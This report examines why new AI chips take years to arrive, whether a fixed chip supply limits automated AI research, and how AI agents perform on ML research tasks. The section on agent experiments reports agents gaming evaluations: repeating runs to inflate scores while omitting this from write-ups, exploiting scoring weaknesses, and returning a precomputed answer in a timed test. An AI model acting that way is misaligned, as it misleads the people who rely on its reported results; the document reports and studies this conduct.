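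New memory factories also take years to start production. Micron announced one in Idaho in September 2022, and at the end of 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027, nearly five years after the announcement. Until then, a start-up with an unusual chip has to compete for memory with companies that have already reserved theirs.

A start-up could avoid some of this competition by keeping a network's weights on the processor itself. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of space. With 200 megabytes on each chip and one byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would need 350 chips. This design might still suit a research project with small networks.

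Even finished chips can sit unused for lack of electricity. Shan and colleagues write that power in data centres limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does, and that grid connections often take longer than construction.

### New kinds of device

Some alternatives to GPUs, including many spiking chips, use ordinary transistors and need only a new design. Others, such as analog chips with new memory materials, need a device that factories don't yet make in large numbers. Hooker gives a lead time of 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials.

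The history of the transistor fits that range, even where the material stayed the same. In the late 1990s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin of silicon that leaks less current than a flat one. Intel began selling processors with a similar design in 2012. After a laboratory makes one good device, a factory has to make billions that behave almost identically, and the new part must survive the heat and chemicals of every later step. Circuit designers also need accurate models of the device before they can use it.

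A new device can fail even after reaching the market. Intel and Micron announced a new kind of memory called 3D XPoint in 2015, after years of development. It was faster than flash storage and cheaper than ordinary memory, but too few customers wanted something in between, and Intel gave it up in 2022.

### Why companies design for proven methods

Hooker's point that a chip's use has to last more than three years follows partly from the size of the design bill. A company that designs its own chip needs to save enough on each one to cover that bill:

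number of chips needed = design cost ÷ saving per chip

If the design costs $500 million and each chip saves $10,000 compared with buying a GPU, a company needs 50,000 chips to break even. A laboratory that wanted 1,000 chips to test an unusual idea would pay $500,000 per chip for the design alone.

Designers also have to guess what people will want to run years later. Jouppi and colleagues wanted the TPU to suit the networks of 2015 and beyond, not just those of 2013. In July 2016, networks of fully connected layers made up 61% of its work in Google's data centres and LSTMs 29%. Convolutional networks, which most architects of neural-network chips had been trying to speed up, made up only 5%. The transformer appeared in 2017.

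OpenAI knows more than most chip designers about the models it will run, yet it also chose a flexible design. Shan and colleagues report that its Jalapeño chip handles matrices of awkward sizes better than Google's TPUs do. They also report that OpenAI rejected separate chips for reading a prompt and writing the answer because the balance between the two keeps changing. But Jalapeño isn't designed for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), so a new way of learning would still need other hardware.

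### Ways to avoid the wait

Researchers can test a new design on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic they can rewire by loading a new configuration. Rewiring an FPGA takes hours, while making a new chip in a factory takes months. Microsoft has used FPGAs to run neural networks for its Bing search engine. However, in 2007 Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose at the University of Toronto found that circuits built only from an FPGA's general-purpose logic took up about 35 times the area of fixed circuits and ran three to five times slower. Hooker adds that even simple algorithms are painful and slow to program on FPGAs.

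An emulator uses many reprogrammable chips to imitate a complete new one. Engineers use it to find faults and write software before the factory delivers the chip. It typically runs at about a thousandth of the final chip's speed, so one second of work takes 17 minutes and a day-long training run would take nearly three years. That is fast enough to check that a design works, but too slow to find out how well a large network learns on it. A software simulator can predict the chip's speed. According to Shan and colleagues, the predictions of OpenAI's simulator came within 5% of the speeds later measured on the Jalapeño chip.

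Small test chips are another option. Several groups can share a set of masks on an older process, which lowers the price of a few square millimetres to tens of thousands of dollars or less. A university can use one to test whether an unusual circuit saves energy, although the circuit will be too small to run a modern language model.

Repurposing an existing chip avoids having to manufacture a new one, as when researchers trained networks on gaming GPUs. AI may make this easier by reducing the programming work. Jalapeño's engineers used OpenAI's models to get three open models running fast within two months, although the original production plan did not include them. For selected parts of one of these open models, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' code. But the chip must be able to do the necessary calculations, and software can't add memory or connections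 that the chip lacks.

### What AI has sped up so far

The longest-running argument about AI in chip design concerns physical layout. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a neural network that places a chip's large memory blocks one at a time, like moves in a game. After placing the last block, the network receives a reward that is higher for shorter wires and less crowding. They reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human engineers, who could take months.

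Other researchers disputed this. A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method as far as it could from the published material. In 2023 the group reported that its rebuilt version generally did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the good ones. Google replied that the group had not first trained the network on other chips, had used much less computing power and had tested older kinds of chip. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and kept it, with an addendum.

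Google went on to use the method, now called AlphaChip, in three generations of TPU, as 新智元's *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026) notes. This is good evidence that the layouts are fit for manufacture. It doesn't show whether the method beats the best alternatives, because outsiders cannot run their own tools on Google's confidential designs. A faster layout step also might not bring tape-out forward by months, since engineers may still be verifying the logic.

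In November 2026 OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes how its models improved the logic circuits in Jalapeño and in other companies' designs. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the publication, one redesigned multiplier took up 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The report also says OpenAI estimates that its models' changes reduced the area of the logic by about 13% in the unit that handles lists of numbers and about 10% in the unit that multiplies matrices. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI had given a figure of 8% for the first unit in August, so the exact figure depends on what is counted.

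These gains make a chip better but don't necessarily make it available sooner. The clearest evidence on time comes from OpenAI's work with the chipmaker AMD. The models rewrote the code for parts of AMD's leading GPU, which improved a combined measure of power, speed and area by up to 14%. OpenAI says this took less than five months and would normally take about a year, a speed-up of about 2.4 times. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture.

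Jalapeño's nine months are harder to interpret. AI helped engineers change, measure and check the design faster, and ServeTheHome reports that they made major changes up to the day they froze the logic. But OpenAI also had a lot of money, an experienced team and Broadcom's help. No similar team built the same chip without AI, so nobody can say how much time AI saved.

Full automation has so far worked on simpler chips. devtake's *An AI agent built a working RISC-V CPU from a 219-word prompt* describes how an agent from the start-up Verkor turned a short specification into a complete processor layout in 12 hours. The agent did this without a team of engineers, which would not have been possible a few years earlier. The processor is about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2010, based on simulation rather than tests of manufactured silicon.

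### If design took a tenth of the time

Jalapeño's dates give a rough idea of what much faster design could achieve. Suppose that AI cuts the time before tape-out by 90% and that everything afterwards takes as long as before:

| Stage | Jalapeño's approximate schedule | With 90% less design time |
|---|---|---|
| Start to tape-out | 16 months | 1.6 months |
| Fabrication and packaging | 6 months | 6 months |
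| Testing, qualification and first deployment | 7 months | 7 months |
| **Total to first use** | **29 months** | **14.6 months** |
| Growth in production until most chips have arrived | 12 months | 12 months |
| **Total to large supply** | **41 months** | **26.6 months** |

A tenfold speed-up in design therefore only halves the time to first use, and cuts the time to a large supply by about a third. Even instant design would leave 13 months before first use. After a tenfold speed-up, preventing mistakes would matter more than designing even faster. A six-month respin would take nearly four times as long as the whole shortened design stage, so a company might do well to spend some of the time it had saved on verification.

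Companies can release chips more often than these totals suggest, because they work on several generations at once. OpenAI was well into designing its second chip while it tested the first. But an idea that arrives after tape-out has to wait for a later generation. Until then, researchers, human or automated, must test it on the chips they have.

Cheaper design might help unusual approaches more than the shorter wait. Of the $500 million in the earlier example, suppose that masks cost $30 million and the rest is design work. If AI cuts the design work by 90%, the bill falls to

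0.1 × $470 million + $30 million = $77 million

and the company breaks even after 7,700 chips instead of 50,000. More approaches could then justify a chip of their own, provided that factories had room for them.

Where factories have no spare capacity, faster design hardly changes when the chips arrive, because engineers can finish the design while a new factory is being built. If the factory takes four years, the company still waits four years. If an approach needs a device that takes 15 years to develop, followed by a project like Jalapeño, the same 90% cut would reduce the total from about 17.4 years to 16.2.

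## Does a fixed supply of chips limit how fast automated research can go?

A new chip takes two to three years to arrive, but a laboratory can start another copy of an AI researcher within minutes if it has a chip to run it on. Research labour could therefore grow a hundredfold while the compute available for experiments stays the same. Economists have a standard formula for estimating how much this would speed up AI research, but nobody knows the value of one of its parameters in this field. Plausible values give anything from a modest speed-up to an enormous one.

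### A formula for chips and labour

The formula is called the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

K is research compute and L is research labour. Y is the speed at which software improves, where "software" means the algorithms used to build AI systems. Each is expressed as a multiple of its level today, so Y = 1 when K = 1 and L = 1. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to compute.

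The number r measures how easily one input can replace the other. If r is 1, the formula adds the two inputs, so enough researchers could make up for having no chips. Replacement gets harder as r falls. At r = 0, the formula becomes a product, K^a × L^(1−a), and extra labour can still increase the speed without limit. When r is below zero, the chips set a maximum speed that extra labour cannot exceed.

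Hiring ten times as many people yields less than ten times the labour, because they would spend part of their time coordinating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter definition of acceleration, under which a fourfold acceleration is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

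Take a = 0.5, r = −0.2 and a fixed supply of chips, K = 1. With ten times the labour, L^r is 10^(−0.2) ≈ 0.63, so

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.63)^(−5) ≈ 2.8

As L grows, L^r shrinks towards zero and the speed approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. The table compares this case with a lower value of r and with a product formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes the product formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

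| Research labour | Speed with r = −0.4 | Speed with r = −0.2 | Speed with labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 13 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 45 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The three versions give similar answers with ten times the labour, but with a thousand times the labour the highest answer is nine times the lowest. Measurements from the early stages of automation will therefore be of little use for predicting the later ones. The ceiling also rises in proportion to the number of chips, so doubling research compute would raise the ceiling from 32 to 64 for a laboratory with r = −0.2.

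### Could the process feed itself?

The number of automated researchers can keep growing on a fixed supply of chips, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more copies. Those copies may then find the next improvement sooner. If this loop keeps accelerating without new hardware, researchers call it a software intelligence explosion.

Suppose that each doubling of efficiency doubles the labour, but the next doubling takes 30% more research effort to find. With r = −0.2, going from 1 to 2 units of labour raises research speed by 40%, which more than offsets the extra difficulty. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units raises it by only 14%, which is not enough to offset it. The loop would therefore speed up at first and slow down later.

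Epoch AI has used this reasoning to argue that compute shortages would stop a software-only acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes the argument at length. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of r for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing that corresponds to r = −0.4. It concluded that the acceleration would stop before software became ten times more efficient. Forethought's reconstruction gives a top speed of about 6 times today's, as in the table.

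Forethought doubts that estimates from factories apply to laboratories. The data behind them often come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Most cover short periods, and estimates of r tend to rise towards zero over longer ones, as firms find new ways of working that suit their inputs. That adjustment takes years in a factory, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

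A better reason to doubt that a fixed supply of chips limits research is that researchers can learn more from the same chips by running experiments on smaller models, designing them more carefully or stopping them once the result is clear. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. An algorithm that is twice as efficient also lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

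Forethought also estimates r from the top speed that research could reach if a laboratory had unlimited brilliant researchers. It considers a top speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so it places r most likely between −0.2 and 0. This estimate relies on a judgement about what such researchers could do, informed by conversations with people in the field. Anyone who expects a low top speed can use the same reasoning to reach a lower r, so the argument adds little evidence of its own.

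Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. A tenfold gain in efficiency raises effective compute as much as having ten times the chips. Ho's much-criticised estimate of the gain over about a decade of actual progress was 22,000-fold.

### What four laboratories spent their money on

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily computing and researchers' labor can replace each other in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages.

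The elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − r), can be estimated from how laboratories respond when wages change relative to the price of computing. If relative wages double and the elasticity is 2, a laboratory will use 2² = 4 times as much compute per employee. If the elasticity is zero, it will keep the same ratio whatever the prices. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements and a fixed supply of chips limits how fast research can go.

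Whitfill and Wu got two incompatible estimates of how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. When they counted research compute in the ordinary way, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so labour could replace compute easily. When they counted experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest training runs, it was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

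Counting near-frontier experiments changes the result because training runs have grown so much. For example, a laboratory might have 100 units of compute for research and use 300 for its largest training run. If a convincing test needs 1% of the largest run, each test uses 3 units and the laboratory can run 33 tests. If both amounts grow 100-fold over some years, to 10,000 and 30,000 units, each test uses 300 units and the laboratory can still run only 33.

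Measured per unit of compute, the price fell and the laboratory bought a hundred times as much, as one would expect if compute can replace people. But the price of each test rose faster than wages, and the laboratory kept paying for tests, as buyers do with something they cannot replace. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they improve the final training run as much as they improve the tests.

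The data can't settle which count is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most cases, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated differently, which would make the inputs mild complements.

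Which count is closer to the truth depends on whether small experiments reliably show which algorithms will work in large models. If they do, a laboratory can run a great many of them, and the first count is closer. The second is closer if the advantage of an idea appears only at scale, which Gundlach's group feared might be true of some ideas.

Forethought answers that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though near-frontier experiments became scarcer as the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This is a fair objection to the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, but the continued progress has other explanations. Laboratories hired many more researchers over the same decade. And if Gundlach's results are right, part of the measured progress came from old ideas becoming more valuable as training runs grew, which would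 not happen with a fixed supply of chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up research at one company. METR had unusual access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

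METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would have exaggerated the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that both estimates mostly concern tasks with clear answers, so they may not apply to messier work.

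METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

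The production function can also be used in reverse, to estimate how much labour a measured acceleration required. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, does this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She starts from the fact that models improve through both software and training compute. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and compute still does, software has to contribute three to double the total from two to four.

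Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that speed grows as the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times as fast takes

2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times the labour

She raises this to perhaps ten times today, because several months of faster progress have used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

That agreement doesn't show that the square-root formula is right. With r = −0.2 and a = 0.5, tripling the speed takes about 12 times the labour instead of 9, which fits the staff's reports at least as well. But this version limits the speedup to 32 times no matter how much labour is added, while Cotra's has no limit. Self-reports at the present level of automation are far too rough to distinguish the two formulas.

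### Was it AI or extra chips?

Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute keeps growing at its old rate. Karthik Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had strong reason to increase it faster, because when AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test and each extra chip becomes more useful. A sensible laboratory would therefore expand research compute roughly in proportion to the gain in labour.

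The formula labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 then divides the credit. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. Applied to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, this gives

0.55 × 80% = 44% for AI labour

0.45 × 80% = 36% for research compute

and leaves the other 20% unexplained. METR's statement about compute does not rule this out, because it concerns the compute used to train models, and Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute used for experiments.

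This argument is about what Anthropic should have done and does not show what it did. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* shows that the company's supply of compute was not fixed. Its spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But that spending includes training and serving customers, and Tadepalli's account holds only if research compute grew faster than before, because steady growth cannot explain an acceleration.

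Tadepalli assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last. In practice, a laboratory may have to take chips away from paying customers, which would limit the increase in compute and make AI responsible for a larger share of the acceleration. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, Tadepalli calculates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute for AI's share to reach 80%.

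Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "due to AI". If Anthropic had taken the AI tools away, it would also have lost its reason to add the extra chips, so AI could deserve the credit for both. If it had kept the tools and frozen its research compute, it would have lost the chips' share. The second comparison is the relevant one for a fixed supply. Suppose software progress tripled because labour and research compute both tripled. With compute frozen, the same labour would have given only

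3^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times the old speed

The division also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress that requires capabilities to improve twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation rather than faster growth in compute. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but Tadepalli's figures make that less clear.

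METR expects no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year. Even if that is true of a company that can buy more chips, it may tell us little about one that can't. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt held up only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't see how METR weighed such evidence.

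### How strong is the loop?

A one-off doubling of research speed is different from a loop that keeps accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, with no growth in human labour or compute, such a loop would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual gain had been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

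Over ten points, a gain of 9% per point compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, and a gain of 15% to 4 times. Cunningham's group calls its estimate a rough calculation and thinks the figure has been rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says that shortages of data, training compute or experiments could each make an acceleration fade, but that the evidence for any of them is not overwhelming.

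The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham's figures imply a gap of only about 1.7 times (15% against 9%). Naam argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain it as ideas get harder to find. He also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is evidence against that claim, but it doesn't refute the others, because Anthropic's resources were growing exponentially too.

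Human judgement may run short before chips do. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute says that AI systems write code, run experiments and in some projects propose their own ideas, but that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. It expects that progress could slow down as well as speed up. If this judgement takes a tenth of a researcher's time and AI does everything else instantly, the researcher works at most ten times as fast, however many copies of the AI are running. With r = −0.2 and a fixed supply of chips, that tenfold speedup would make research as a whole 2.8 times as fast.

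Experiments that vary one input at a time would give better evidence. A laboratory could give similar teams the same AI tools but different amounts of compute, then compare how much each team improves a training method. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how far labour can replace compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for experiments because experts disagree widely about the bottlenecks. But a trial lasting a few weeks would miss the slower reorganisation that Forethought expects.

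### Speed along a given path

All of these models treat progress as a single quantity that research produces faster or slower. That works best while the field keeps improving the same kind of system. In 2016, someone could have fitted the formula to laboratories working on LSTMs and predicted how much faster LSTMs would improve with ten times the researchers, but not whether one of those researchers would invent the transformer.

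A change of method can also change the formula. Suppose a new kind of network uses only a hundredth of a GPU's capacity, so that the laboratory's chips are worth K = 0.01 for research on it. If r stays at −0.2, a thousand times the labour gives

Y = (0.5 × 0.01^(−0.2) + 0.5 × 1,000^(−0.2))^(−5) ≈ 0.2

The automated laboratory would study the new network at a fifth of the speed at which people study today's networks, and even unlimited labour would raise that only to about a third. If the method needs months of measurements from real robots, those measurements are the scarce input, and the formula doesn't include them.

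Other new methods might take very little compute to discover. By Barnett's figures, one H100 at full speed could do all the training in the original transformer paper in about half a day. A laboratory with thousands of these chips could run many experiments of that size at once, so a fixed supply of chips would limit it much less than a shortage of ideas worth testing.

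## On a fixed compute budget, do AI researchers find new methods or refine old ones?

Several groups have given AI agents a machine-learning problem and a fixed amount of computing power to solve it. An agent here is a language model that writes code, runs experiments and decides what to try next. The agents usually improved on their starting point, mostly by tuning it or combining published techniques, but they rarely came up with a new method. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the models and how much to the budgets and evaluation methods used in the experiments.

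### Matching a paper the agent has not seen

One way to test whether an AI agent can invent is to ask it for something that people invented too recently for it to know about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, a test of this kind by Epoch AI. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO is a method for post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique that beat a strong existing method. They had no internet access and had to do everything themselves, from thinking of ideas to deciding when to stop.

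Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15% when training times were similar and only legitimate improvements were counted, and even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look good. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A laboratory using such agents would have to check each result, which would take staff time and probably compute.

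Knowing about SDPO was not enough for the agents to match its results. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but still did worse than the original. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when it had the paper's full text. So the agents had trouble making a good idea work, as well as finding one.

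The comparison is harsh on the agents in one respect, because Epoch AI chose SDPO for its success. Nobody knows how many human groups used as much compute on ideas that failed. A fairer test would give the same problem and the same 3,000 GPU-hours to people who had not read the paper.

### What the agents changed

Broader tests give similar results. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks, such as developing a model or making a program run faster. Each task started with a working but deliberately poor program, which the model had 2 to 12 hours to improve. Every model tried every task three times. The researchers kept the best of the three attempts for each model and task, 252 solutions in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into types.

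The largest group, 111 solutions or 44%, added several established techniques to a standard approach. Only three solutions counted as new approaches. In one, Kimi K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the parts of the picture were moving and shifting them accordingly. The components were familiar, but using them that way was not an obvious extension of the standard approaches to the task. Another 16 solutions exploited weaknesses in the scoring. In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated an answer during the warm-up and returned it in the timed test, which raised its score without making the calculation faster.

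The count of three may be too low. People reviewed every solution that Opus had labelled new, so they could remove labels but not find new approaches that Opus had missed. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the setup can produce very different verdicts from LLM judges. The study that produced the count also has no human comparison. If experts had spent a few hours on the same tasks, most of their solutions might also have been combinations of known techniques, as most gains in the NanoGPT speedrun were.

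The pattern held when agents made more attempts at fewer tasks. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 1,197 trials on three training problems without human help. For one problem, each trial had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a language model that fitted into 16 megabytes. After 900 trials, the agents had improved on a leading public entry by 0.81%. On another problem they raised the score by 38.7%, partly because one agent found a faster way to run the attention calculation, which left time to train on more text. Ning's group says that the agents proposed nothing as structurally novel as the transformer, though hardly any human research does either.

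### Tuning settings or writing new algorithms

Refinement can mean anything from adjusting a number to rewriting part of a network. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, measured the proportions. They built a system in which a language model proposes ideas and writes the code, GPUs test them, and the model sees the results before proposing more. In one task, each idea got 25 minutes to train a small language model on text, and a lower loss was better. Each language model produced 800 ideas over ten rounds. If every test used eight GPUs for the full time, that comes to

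800 × 8 × 25 ÷ 60 ≈ 2,700 GPU-hours

or nearly as much as each agent had in InnovationEval. The group separated ideas that only changed existing settings from "algorithmic" ideas, which needed new code. The starting program had a loss of 3.255.

| Model | Share of ideas needing new code | Settings: average loss | New code: average loss | Settings: best loss | New code: best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
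| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 3.254 | 3.894 | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.7% | 3.251 | 3.679 | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.3% | 3.329 | 3.419 | 3.147 | 3.141 |

Most of the models' ideas needed new code, not just different settings. On average, the ideas that needed new code made the network worse, and the best of them beat the best change of settings only narrowly or not at all. A cautious researcher with few tests left would therefore do better to tune settings. The top solution, from Opus, combined tuning with several changes to the network and cut the time to reach the speedrun's target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with 2.1 minutes for the best human entry at the time.

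Tuning an existing method worked best on a second task, post-training a small model to improve its mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler version of the standard method worked better, then adjusted its settings until accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford class given the same assignment reached 68.8%.

Some of the proposals closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models could not look anything up. One proposal mixed information from the previous two or three tokens into each token before the attention step. This suggests that models can produce ideas new enough for people to publish. It is weaker evidence that they could find ideas that human researchers are not already close to.

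### Keeping only what helps

In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, an agent edits a training program and runs it for five minutes. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it discards the change. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer version of nanochat in two days and kept about 20.

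For a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. He wrote on Hacker News that it came back with a lot of tuning but also with new connections inside the network, some of which helped. These connections changed the network's design, but they came from the speedrun, where people had already tested them.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent under the same kind of rule for ten weeks as it tried to improve an unusual image network, which compares features with one another instead of comparing positions in the picture. The agent tested about 100 ideas in roughly 2,400 GPU-hours, and a typical run lasted two and a half hours. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 eventually rose by 27 percentage points, 21 of which came from the first idea, adding a standard component that the network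 lacked. In the first phase, four of the first six ideas helped, but only six of the last 29 did.

Progress picked up after the researchers gave the agent access to published papers, let it make more changes to the code and asked for new mechanisms. The share of its ideas that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. Because the researchers took these steps all at once, the study can't show which one mattered. Later, on ImageNet, the agent got stuck again. It wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another variation on its existing design.

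Safdar and Saadeldin blame the model less than the rule that an agent must improve on its current best design at every step. Under that rule, an agent can't go back to an abandoned design or combine two changes that fail separately but would work together. Their evidence is one run by one agent, but Li's group had some success with instructions that reminded agents to try a larger change when progress stalled. On one task, an agent then rewrote its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

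Training a model on the test results of its ideas can lead it to propose safer ones. Si's group rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, according to how well its ideas scored. Proposals that were one of two simple, reliable changes rose from 51 in every 128 at first to 119 by the end. The average score rose, but the best score, which matters most in a search for breakthroughs, showed no clear improvement.

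### What a short test can miss

Short tests may push agents to refine old methods rather than look for new ones. This is an inference from how the tests work, because none of these studies gave the same agents the same problem with both short and long runs.

A five-minute run favours changes that help at once. Suppose that a new design needs twice as much compute as the old one at the size of the test, but that its relative efficiency grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's did in Gundlach's experiments. It would break even at about 12 times the compute of the test. At 1,000 times, it would need only

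2 ÷ 1,000^0.28 ≈ 0.29

times as much compute as the old design. An agent that keeps only what helps in the test would have discarded it on the first day.

A time limit also penalises slow code, and code for an unfamiliar idea is usually slow at first. If a new kind of layer learns 50% more from each example but runs at a fifth of the speed, it learns only 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 times as much in five minutes. Years of work by good programmers might reverse that result, but by then the agent has gone on to test other ideas. The New Guard, a website that used autoresearch to run 127 experiments on a laptop GPU, reports that every "smart" technique made things worse and that only making the model faster helped. This is an anecdote from one small machine, but the result is unsurprising. Complicated ideas may not run at all. In Si's experiments, the ideas that Qwen3-30B produced after the longest reasoning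 were the least likely to lead to working code.

A single test is weak evidence about an idea whose effect is small. If each of 700 useless changes had a 3% chance of looking good by luck, an agent would keep about 21 of them. A good idea can also fail because one program implemented it badly. In *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote several independent programs for each of a set of ideas about classifying tabular data. The programs that had scored best in development beat the baseline by 0.48 percentage points in one setup and 0.80 in another. Fresh programs for the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks account for much of the difference, and nobody has repeated the exercise with large neural networks. Testing each idea several times makes these mistakes less likely, but it leaves fewer tests for other ideas.

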